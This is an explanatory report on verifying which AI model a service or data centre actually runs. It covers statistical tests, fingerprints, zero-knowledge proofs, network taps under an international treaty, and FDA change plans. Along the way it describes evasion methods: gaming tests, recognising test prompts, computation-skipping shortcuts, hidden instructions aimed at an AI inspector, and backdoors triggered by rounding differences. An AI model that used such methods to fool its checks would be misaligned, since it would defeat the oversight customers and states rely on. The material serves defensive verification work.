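A customer without the provider's seed can still compare many answers at once. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. The customer chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference model, then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If the service runs the promised model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble one another.

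The customer can find out how large a gap chance alone can produce by drawing both sets from the reference model a thousand times. With the threshold set to give false alarms 5% of the time, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap to a completely different model, but detected swaps within the Llama family only about three times in four.

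Gao and colleagues then used the test on nine companies that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints. Testing each endpoint cost less than $1. At the 5% threshold, the test would flag one or two of 31 endpoints by chance even if all of them ran the published models, so most of the 11 were probably real differences. Some endpoints were further from Meta's published weights than an entirely different model would have been. The test cannot distinguish between cheating, a bug and an undisclosed setting.

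A dishonest provider may be able to adjust a service until it passes a statistical check. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a different check, which measures how likely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. They lowered the temperature of a compressed model until that average matched, and the check then did little better than guessing, though Token-DiFR still detected the compression. They did not try this on Gao's test, which compares whole answers and might be harder to fool.

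The same approach works for other kinds of behavior. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to the tools a service chooses. It gives two services the same tasks and compares how often they choose each tool. The test could be useful for models like Kimi K2.

A much shorter answer may be enough to identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models to name a random number, colour, animal or city, or to flip a coin. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner asked ten such questions in four languages and combined each model's answers into a fingerprint. The whole study used about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

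To verify a service, the customer measures the distance between the service's fingerprint and one from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. When Bruckner set the cut-off so that the test was as likely to reject a genuine model as to accept an impostor, each error rate was 7.3%. With eight question-and-language combinations (about 120 one-word answers) instead of 40, each rate was 10.6%.

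An error rate of 7.3% is too high to support an accusation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services run the wrong model. The test would catch about 46 of them but would also flag about 69 of the 950 that run the right one, so only 40% of the flagged services would be running the wrong model. The substitutes in these trials were different models, so the error rate does not apply to a compressed copy of the promised model. Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, because their one-word answers come from a longer process.

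Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the fingerprints differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Updated weights, disclosed compression or caching could explain such gaps, and Bruckner does not present the gaps as evidence of fraud.

### Comparing a closed service with its own past

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and if it is also the provider, there may be no independent copy to compare with. The customer can then use the service's own earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues propose for detecting changes over time. This comparison can show that the service has changed, but not that it ran the right model in the first place. The hospital could reduce this problem by having the laboratory save several hundred answers during its original test.

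The hospital should compare later samples with that first set. If it compared each month only with the previous one, a provider could make a series of changes, each too small to detect. Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. If an honest, unchanged service has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Lowering the monthly chance to about 0.4% would bring the yearly figure back to 5%, but the hospital would need more answers to detect the same change.

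Faults that affect few requests would still go undetected. When Anthropic's routing bug began, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from the wrong servers. A sample of the same size from the worst hour would have contained about 40.

The contract may also allow the detected change, so the hospital needs the provider's record of changes to interpret the result. If no recorded change accounts for the shift, the hospital has reason to ask questions or repeat the laboratory's tests.

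### Providers that recognise the test

A provider can pass any of these tests if it recognises the test questions and sends only those to the promised model. Bruckner distinguishes this provider from one that substitutes another model without looking at the requests, and from one that tries to imitate the promised model's habits on every simple question. Bruckner thinks imitating the promised model well enough to pass would cost nearly as much as running it.

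Bruckner suggests rewording the questions each time and mixing them with ordinary requests to hide them from a provider that looks for test prompts, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive rewording. A hospital would also have trouble hiding these questions, because its pharmacists rarely ask for a random animal, let alone 15 times. It could instead use Gao's test, with prompts drawn from its own past questions and sent from its ordinary account. Repeating each question ten times might attract attention, so the hospital should spread the repetitions over several days and different users.

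Token-DiFR avoids most of this problem if the provider uses an agreed seed for every request. The hospital can save all the answers and later choose at random which ones the laboratory will check, when it is too late for the provider to switch to the promised model. The provider must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the question, or it could try many seeds until one happened to fit a cheaper model's answer.

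### Why customers still depend on the provider

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of AI services, including 50 proposed defences. Ten of the defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from the provider, and customers cannot adopt any of these without the provider's help. They include attested GPUs and zero-knowledge proofs. Most of the others in this group of ten let customers get an answer without showing the provider the question, which is a different problem from checking the model.

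The review found six defences that customers can use against the provider on their own. Five disguise or withhold private details in the customer's prompts, and only the sixth, Gao's test, checks what the provider is running. The review missed other such checks because its search was not exhaustive and ended in June 2026, just before Bruckner's study. Karvonen and colleagues describe another, which compares each token from a service with the reference model's ranking of possible tokens. It also needs a reference copy and has trouble detecting 8-bit compression.

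None of these tests can check whether a customer's bill is accurate. Many services charge for reasoning that the customer never sees, and it is often more than ten times as long as the answer. A provider could overstate the length of this reasoning without changing the answer. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used.

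A hospital with enough bargaining power can have its contract require the provider to accept a seed with each request, disclose how it picks tokens and give the laboratory a copy of the weights.

### When the model is the right one

A service can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for about two months that its work had deteriorated. Willison (2026) relayed the company's explanation that the cause was three faults in the software around the models, not the models themselves. One was a bug in a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. The bug deleted it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal tests missed all three faults, partly because they were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a change to the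 prompt. A test that queried the model without the surrounding software would have found nothing wrong.

Token-DiFR would also miss the effect of opening the hospital's pharmacist service to patients. The share of dangerous answers could rise above the agreed limit while every answer passed the test, because the reference model would give the same dangerous answers to the same questions.

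## Mathematical proofs that the promised model produced an answer

A verifier needs the weights to replay an answer through a reference model, but the provider of a closed model won't give them to its customers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs instead. The hospital would check each proof on an ordinary computer, using only the published commitment, its own question and the answer. It would not see the weights or the system prompt, and would not have to trust a chipmaker's keys.

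A proof could also help to check the bill. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity to mean that the answers closely match those of the contracted model and that the charge follows the published price for the tokens used. A proof can cover the model's hidden reasoning, and therefore the number of tokens in it.

### How a short check covers a long computation

A model performs billions of additions and multiplications for each token, and a proof system expresses them as equations. The verifier checks many of these equations together instead of one by one. Suppose the provider claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical. The verifier can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial, so that the list 3, 5, 2 becomes 3 + 5x + 2x², and compare the two polynomials at a random x. Two different polynomials of this length have equal values at fewer than a million points. *Sable*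 (Solberg, 2026) draws many of its random points from a number system with about 2^124 elements. At such a point, two different lists would give the same value with a probability below 2^−104, so a single comparison can replace a million.

The provider must commit to both lists before it learns x. To avoid a live exchange with the verifier, it usually computes x by hashing its commitments, which lets anyone check the proof later. But a dishonest provider can keep changing a commitment slightly until it gets an x that lets a false proof pass, so designers must allow for an enormous number of attempts. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also mixes in random numbers that mask the values the verifier sees.

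### Proofs about an integer copy of the model

Early systems were slow. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to make a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

Newer systems handle larger models, but proving still takes far longer than answering. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of a reply, while Solberg's system, Sable, checks the whole reply. For a model with 32 billion weights, Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for about 6 cents. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge,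 and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

All these systems also prove something about a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because the proofs need exact results and ordinary inference involves rounding. For the 32-billion-weight model, Solberg found that the copy's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the difference may matter little for many tasks.

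Solberg proposes that the provider serve the integer copy, and the hospital's laboratory should then test the copy too. If the provider serves the original instead, some honest answers won't match the copy and the provider can't prove them. Song points out that these failures also leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden calculations.

### Checking random pieces of the real computation

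FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song, proves facts about the computation that the provider actually ran. Before serving customers, the provider publishes a commitment, called a model ID, that fixes the weights, their precision, the system prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the rounding error allowed in each kind of operation. A one-time setup proof shows that the provider has prepared the committed weights correctly.

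The provider then serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with small software additions that record the inputs and outputs of each major operation. The customer includes a new random number with every question, so the provider can't reuse an old answer and its proof.

When the answer is complete, the provider commits to the whole record of the computation. A hash of that commitment and the answer then determines which pieces to check. For each selected piece, the provider proves that the recorded output is close enough to the correct result for the recorded inputs and the committed weights. The proof hides which pieces were checked, since their positions could reveal the model's design.

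Song allows an error of up to 1 part in 256 when the software stores a number in a common 16-bit format. If the correct result is 200, the recorded one may lie between about 199.2 and 200.8, plus a small allowance for rounding during the calculation. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so the permitted errors don't build up from one piece to the next. When Song compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, the largest errors in the affected pieces were typically hundreds of times the tolerance.

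### How many pieces to check

Song divides the work into three pools, one each for processing the prompt, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. With a single pool, a provider could cheat on short answers to long questions. If the hospital sends a 10,000-token patient record and receives a 500-token answer, generating the answer is about 5% of the work. The provider could use a cheap model to write the whole answer, and about 95% of the computation would still be correct.

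By default, Song's guarantee covers any response in which at least half of a pool is bad. A random draw from that pool has at most a 1/2 chance of picking a good piece, so the chance that all 105 draws pick good pieces is at most 2^−105. The provider can get a new sample by changing a random value in its commitment, but even with 2^64 attempts (about 18 billion billion), its chance of succeeding at least once is at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, or about 1 in 2 trillion. If the provider had only one attempt, 41 draws would give the same assurance.

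A customer can make retries harder by supplying the random value after the provider has committed to its record. Song then uses 51 draws per pool, which keeps the chance of success below 1 in a million over about a billion attempts.

Detecting a smaller bad share s at the default level of assurance requires enough draws k that (1 − s)^k ≤ 2^−105.

| Smallest bad share covered | Draws per pool | Draws in all three pools | Proving cost relative to the default |
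|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 3/10 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 1/5 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 1/10 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By the same formula, covering a bad share of 1 in 100 would take 7,242 draws per pool.

Song writes that, under the default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. The formal guarantee does not rule out cheating on this scale, but it would take a vast number of attempts because a proof fails whenever a draw lands on a bad piece. Smaller cheats need far fewer attempts. If 10% of one pool is bad, the provider would succeed after about 64,000 attempts on average, and each attempt can require little more than computing a new hash.

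A single token can matter more to the hospital than half the computation. Suppose the provider changes only the dose, which is one token in a 300-token answer. The other tokens would pass the check because the model would have continued normally from the altered dose. The 105 draws would include the dose token about 30% of the time, so the altered answer would usually pass on the first attempt. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

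### Times, model sizes and false rejections

Song's test with the most draws used all 315 on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. The model took 3.84 seconds to answer, and the proof took about 65 minutes on a consumer GPU, roughly 1,000 times as long. An ordinary processor checked the proof in 12 seconds. A later version produced a proof with 153 draws in about nine and a half minutes on a more powerful GPU, which was still about 100 times as long as answering.

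Tests on larger models were less complete. For Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, Song made a proof in about four and a half minutes but used only six draws, two per pool. A provider that cheated on half of one pool would pass this check one time in four. The test on a 30-billion-weight model covered only one component, with public weights, and did not connect the proof to the answer the customer received. It is therefore unclear how long a full proof would take for a model as large as those leading companies sell.

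Because each proof takes so much computing, Song suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the provider has committed to its records. This would roughly double the provider's total computing. To catch a provider that substitutes another model on 1 in 100 answers, the hospital would again need 299 proofs, which it would collect over about 30,000 answers. The proofs would arrive minutes or hours after the answers, and a pharmacist may already have acted on the answers by then.

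An honest provider must also be able to prove its answers. Across five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million pieces of matrix multiplication and similar work, or among 1.96 million records of other operations. By the rule of three, the first result is still consistent with a false rejection rate of about 1 in 600,000 per piece. At that rate, a proof with 315 draws could fail for about one in 2,000 honest answers, even if each draw involved only one piece. Song's target is about one failure in a million, and to reach it he relies on a mathematical argument that holds only if the provider's software keeps to the committed rounding limits.

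A default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, breaks those limits by letting some long sums use lower precision to save time. With this setting on, 2,268 of 3,024 recorded rows from two types of operation in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the tolerance by up to 31 times. An honest provider that overlooked the setting would fail its own checks. In Song's tests, turning the setting off and computing the final scores at higher precision slowed the service by 1% to 3%.

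### Shortcuts that pass the checks

While testing an early design, Song found a cheat that satisfied almost every check. It skipped half of the model's layers and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped operations. Zero times any weight is zero, so the outputs recorded for those operations were correct. The cheat saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% of the work counted as faulty. Song changed the accounting so that a fault also counts against nearby later operations that depend on it.

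The guarantee does not cover a related shortcut, in which a provider sets the model's internal record of the prompt to zero partway through the layers and leaves the later layers consistent with those zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers. Song considers the shortcut unlikely in practice because its only purpose would be to defeat this particular proof system, but a provider under inspection would have a reason to do that.

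Providers could also ignore parts of a long prompt that barely affect each token. The resulting errors can be as small as ordinary rounding errors, so the checks have to accept them. In tests where a cheating provider knew in advance which parts mattered least, it could save 12% to 15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 52% to 55% at about 32,000. Recording one more number for each step cut these savings by about a third to a half.

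The software that makes and checks the proofs can contain mistakes too. Song used the proof checker Lean to verify much of the mathematics, but not the link between the theorems and the code that builds the proofs.

### Linking a commitment to a tested model

A valid proof links an answer to a model ID, but the hospital also needs to know what kind of model that ID refers to. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns. Running this model takes little computation, and the provider can truthfully prove that every answer came from the committed weights.

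For an open model, anyone can download the weights and compute Sable's commitment to them. For a closed model, someone the hospital trusts has to confirm that the model ID belongs to the model that was tested. The laboratory could receive the weights, the settings and the secret random values used in the commitment, recompute the model ID and sign a statement that it tested this model. It could also test the service from outside and ask for proofs with the test answers, which would tie the results to the ID without giving the laboratory the weights. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, proving all 30,000 answers would take about 198 days on one GPU, while proving a random 1% would take about two days.

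After each update, the hospital has proofs about an untested model until the laboratory tests the updated model. New weights need a new commitment and a new setup proof, which took about an hour for Qwen3-0.6B. If only the system prompt changes, the provider can reuse the commitment to the weights, but it still gets a new model ID and, in the current version, has to repeat the setup proof. After an edit like the one to Grok's prompt, the provider would have to publish a new ID or its proofs would fail. The hospital would learn that something had changed, but not whether it was one sentence of the prompt or the entire model, because Song's design hides the difference.

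Even a perfect link between an answer and the promised model would not show that the model behaves acceptably. The proof can be valid when the answer gives the wrong dose, so the hospital still has to count the errors.

A model can also contain a backdoor, which Song's system does not try to detect. He cites research in which someone altered a model so that normally harmless rounding differences between serving programs changed its answers. Such a model could behave well on the laboratory's computers and badly on the provider's, even though every operation stayed within the tolerance. The laboratory should therefore run its tests on the same software and hardware the provider uses for customers.

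## AI data centres under an agreement between states

A state that catches a rival breaking its promises about AI can't sue or find another supplier, as the hospital could with its provider. The provider may also be a government that controls the data centres, the guards and the courts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, that would delay superintelligent AI until someone could develop it safely. MIRI suggests monitoring training runs above 10^22 arithmetic operations and banning those above 10^24. A thousand Nvidia H100 processors would reach the upper limit in about a month if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

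### Declared and undeclared computing

According to Mauricio Baker and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier has to show both that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state does no undeclared computing.

A state could break the rules in four ways. It could lie about what its chips did, declare the work honestly and hope that nobody notices the violation, do undeclared work on chips the verifier knows about, or do undeclared work in a hidden data centre. If the verifier rules out all four, the state can't have broken the rules with a large amount of computing. Baker and colleagues define "large" as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. MIRI's limit is below that scale, so checking it would take more precise methods.

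A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever method is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared data centres but find only 30% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden one, and better equipment at the declared sites won't make inspectors more likely to find it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to track AI chips instead of searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and satellite images rarely show which ones contain AI chips. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Older chips are harder to track because millions were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training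 run over several sites, so inspectors may have to account for clusters as small as 5,000 chips.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each would, if fully developed, cover both declared and undeclared computing.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and model behind each result | A rival may have designed the chips or broken their security | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
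| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The most thorough taps need redesigned network hardware | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Too imprecise to detect small violations | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know and will report | A state can choose a few loyal people | Soon |
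| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Some people lie well | Soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, messages and plans | Other states can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

Security features in the chips would give the most detailed evidence, since the chips could sign a record of every job. But states would have to trust a kind of hardware whose security researchers have repeatedly broken. In 2025, for example, researchers forged attestations from secure enclaves.

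Analog sensors measure a chip from the outside. The verifier estimates how much time and power the declared work should take and looks for jobs that run too slowly or chips that draw too much power. If the estimate can be wrong by 5%, a state with 100,000 chips could hide the work of about 5,000 of them.

Staff can reveal what instruments miss, including attempts to tamper with the instruments. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. People whom a government has picked for loyalty and keeps under surveillance may be far less likely to talk. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reports and regular in-person meetings with inspectors. They also warn that AI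 may allow projects to run with fewer staff.

States have long used national intelligence in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself.

### MIRI's design for states that share no trusted chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes how two hostile states could use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, without either trusting the other's electronics. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps.

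The taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each question sent to the model and each answer it returns passes through a tap, mixed with everything else on the cable. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data as a commitment, without interpreting the data, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

The provider has to make sure the verifier's tap doesn't send out secrets along with the hashes. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the provider a copy of everything the tap sends, and the provider recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. The provider also converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the verifier's device, which confirms that the provider hasn't altered the hashes.

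The provider keeps the original data and lists what each run of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choices over a one-way link to an isolated auditing room inside the data centre. The provider then has to produce the matching data.

The auditing room contains at least three small computer clusters from separate supply chains, including one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reconstructs the question and answer, and reruns the model. An exact match is possible if the provider has recorded details such as the chip type, the software and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a model with 4 billion weights.

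The chips that are fast enough to rerun a large model are too complex for anyone to be sure they haven't been corrupted. Each cluster therefore also has a simple processor, which sends the fast chips the question but not the answer the provider reported, so that a corrupted chip can't copy that answer. The simple processor itself then compares the chips' answer with the reported one.

Finally, the clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts match. If they find no problem, they release only the hashes they checked. If they find a violation, they can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

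Both states have to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitters, which both can examine under a microscope. Cankaya thinks researchers should give low priority to developing AI chips that two rivals could both trust. He writes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics of that kind and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### A banned model with a false label

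Suppose an agreement allows a state to serve only approved models from a declared data centre, but the state secretly uses it to run a banned model that writes malicious software. The banned model produces 5% of the data centre's answers, and the state lists them as coming from an approved model. Power meters might miss this, because 5% could fall within their margin of error.

The taps record the hashes of these answers along with all the others. If the verifier checks 59 random answers, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one from the banned model. If the state then claims to have lost the data for that answer, or supplies altered data, it fails the check immediately. If it supplies the real data with the false label, the approved model produces a different answer in the auditing room. If it names the banned model, it admits the violation.

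The state could cheat on a smaller share of answers. Cankaya estimates the computing needed to check a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, with zero-knowledge proofs in place of the auditing room. For a model with 13 billion weights, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Violations could still number almost 5 million a day, but a state that cheated at that rate would have a 5% chance of escaping detection each day, and less than a one-in-a-million chance over five days.

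A lower chance of detection may be enough to deter a state that would lose heavily if exposed. Under the rule Cankaya uses, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any chance above 10% is enough. Three random checks would give that chance in the 5% case, but the deterrent also depends on other states being willing to impose the loss.

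The state could avoid the taps, for example by sending the questions and answers by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could use shielding, filters and jamming to keep such side channels below about a thousand bits per second, but could not easily eliminate them. At that speed, 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about 25 years to leave the building. A 500-token answer would take about nine seconds, so the state could still get about 10,000 answers a day.

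The state could also use an approved model to write the malicious software. The rerun would then match perfectly, and the violation would be detected only if the screening software identified the purpose of the request. That software would probably include an AI inspector, which the state could try to mislead with instructions hidden in the text.

If the state trained the banned model in the same data centre, the taps might record little of the work, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another over links that are much faster and cost more to tap. The taps would record nothing if the state moved the banned model to a hidden data centre.

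When a check fails, the state can blame a faulty memory chip. If the verifier accepts such excuses, the checks no longer deter cheating, but if it treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal rate of faults in advance and agreeing on steps that reveal progressively more data until both sides know the cause, but leaves the details of the investigation open.

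### Flexible guarantees and who may change them

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a three-part study, describes another device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It combines a processor that monitors an AI chip with a secure case around both. A case that reveals tampering is enough for checking past work. To guarantee future behaviour, the device must also be able to disable the AI chip permanently when someone tries to break in.

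The rules in a flexHEG can change after installation, but the processor accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. Different kinds of update can require different approvals. Without updates, an agreement could quickly become obsolete. A limit of 10^24 operations, for example, becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer operations, and replacing the devices in millions of servers would take years. Updates also let the parties repair flaws, which the owners of older YubiKeys can't do.

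Anyone who controls the updates can weaken the rules on every device at once. An attacker would have to steal or extort enough approval keys, or find a flaw in the software that checks them. An update may also change the rules for approving later updates, so one bad update could give an attacker permanent control. If the devices can disable chips, a state that gained this control could threaten to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories.

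If every update needs the approval of both states, neither can impose a rule on the other, but either can block an urgent repair. If any three of five parties can approve an update, repairs are easier to approve, but three parties could impose a rule on the other two. The parties could allow any three of the five to approve repairs and require both rival states to approve new limits or voting rules. They would then have to agree on what counts as a repair.

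The danger is much smaller if the device can only report. A malicious update could still falsify evidence or leak data, but it could not stop the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for chips that need regular licences to keep running. The verifier would watch the state's own computers issue the licences but could not block them. For rivals, a device that only reports seems the better choice to start with, even though it can't stop a violation.

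### How soon states could start

The two MIRI reports and the Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) give different lead times, partly because they cover different equipment.

| Method | Estimated lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
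| Taps and similar devices | Weeks or months to deploy (a design goal) | Cankaya |
| Single-purpose devices outside the chips | Possibly several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Location-reporting flexHEG added beside existing chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, 1 more to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features in AI chips | At least 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| flexHEG built into most leading chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

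The last estimate allows one to four years to change the chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones.

The estimates of months and years for devices outside the chip disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different conditions. Harack and colleagues consider simple devices in buildings under constant watch, while Scher and Thiergart include a case where the devices must resist a government with plenty of time to attack them. A complete system also takes longer to develop than its parts. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious work.

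Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement made at short notice. They agree that most of the technology isn't ready, but argue that physical access can often replace it. For example, inspectors could divide chips into groups of about 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Sending text answers takes little data, but chips in a training run must constantly exchange updates. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limits would also hamper image and video services, and a new training method that exchanges less data could get around them.

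The reports also differ on how much to rely on information from staff. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues consider them useful alongside other checks but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. The calculations above favour the more cautious view, because a government can keep a secret project small.

Researchers also disagree about where the reruns should take place. Harack and colleagues want the states to build and guard a neutral data centre together, and each state to send encrypted data there. Cankaya wants confidential data to stay inside the provider's building, even if it is encrypted. A neutral site would mean fewer rooms to guard, but a state would have to let its most valuable models leave its territory.

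### Secrecy, abuse of power and untested parts

Governments may refuse to let a rival's equipment near their models or military work. The designs reduce what the equipment can send out, but the verifier's computer in the auditing room still handles the original data. Cankaya writes that leaking even a few bits from that room could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so 128 such faults could reveal a 128-bit encryption key. He therefore proposes limiting the number of faults allowed before an investigation begins.

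Declaring the locations of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it.

Governments could also use the monitoring equipment to watch their own citizens or concentrate power. The treaty's drafters acknowledge "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the risk is greater without a treaty. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any penalty. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews. Monitoring is more likely to stay limited to large clusters if only large data centres contain the devices, because a government would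 have to install more hardware to extend it.

Much of the equipment doesn't exist, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Cankaya's draft, which cites work from June 2026, lists several missing parts. Nobody has built a tamper-resistant version of the filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and he knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the network can show which server holds a piece of data.

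Some parts of a verification system are being tested in the laboratory. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing network taps and a way to prove that a server's memory contains nothing undeclared, by filling it with random data and asking for pieces of that data back. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector to classify chips as training or running a model from readings such as power and temperature. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used existing secure hardware for confidential safety tests. All the parties cooperated, so the pilot did not test the hardware against a hostile government.

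Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware mechanisms. Together, these sums would buy at most about 470 H100 processors at $30,000 each.

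## Medical AI: limits on change agreed before release

Medicine already has binding rules for AI products that change after release. In the United States, a maker normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that often retrains its software faces much the same choice as the maker of a certified firewall, between fixing a product and keeping its approval. The maker can avoid some of these applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

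### What a change plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. A description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining on new scans or accepting images from another camera. A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the scores that the new version must reach. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will limit the risks. The current version of the guidance (2025) keeps these parts.

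The guidance is only advice, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the devices or go to court to stop their sale. If a new version misses a required score, the maker should record the failure and abandon the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its plan lets the maker extend the program to more smartphones if their cameras are good enough. The maker would have to apply again to use thermal cameras or to offer the program directly to patients. A similar rule would stop the hospital's provider from opening its pharmacist service to patients without new approval, even if the provider didn't change the model's weights.

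The guidance also tells makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Suppose a plan allowed each update to lose up to 3 percentage points of sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates that lost 2 points each would all pass, and sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80%. If the maker also compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would be 4 points.

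The maker runs these tests itself and keeps the results in its records. FDA inspectors can ask for the records, but the agency does not approve each update and does not plan to re-review past updates when the maker submits its next application. A dishonest maker could therefore falsify a test and release the update before anyone outside the company looked at it.

Few makers had such plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, and 28 of them had such a plan.

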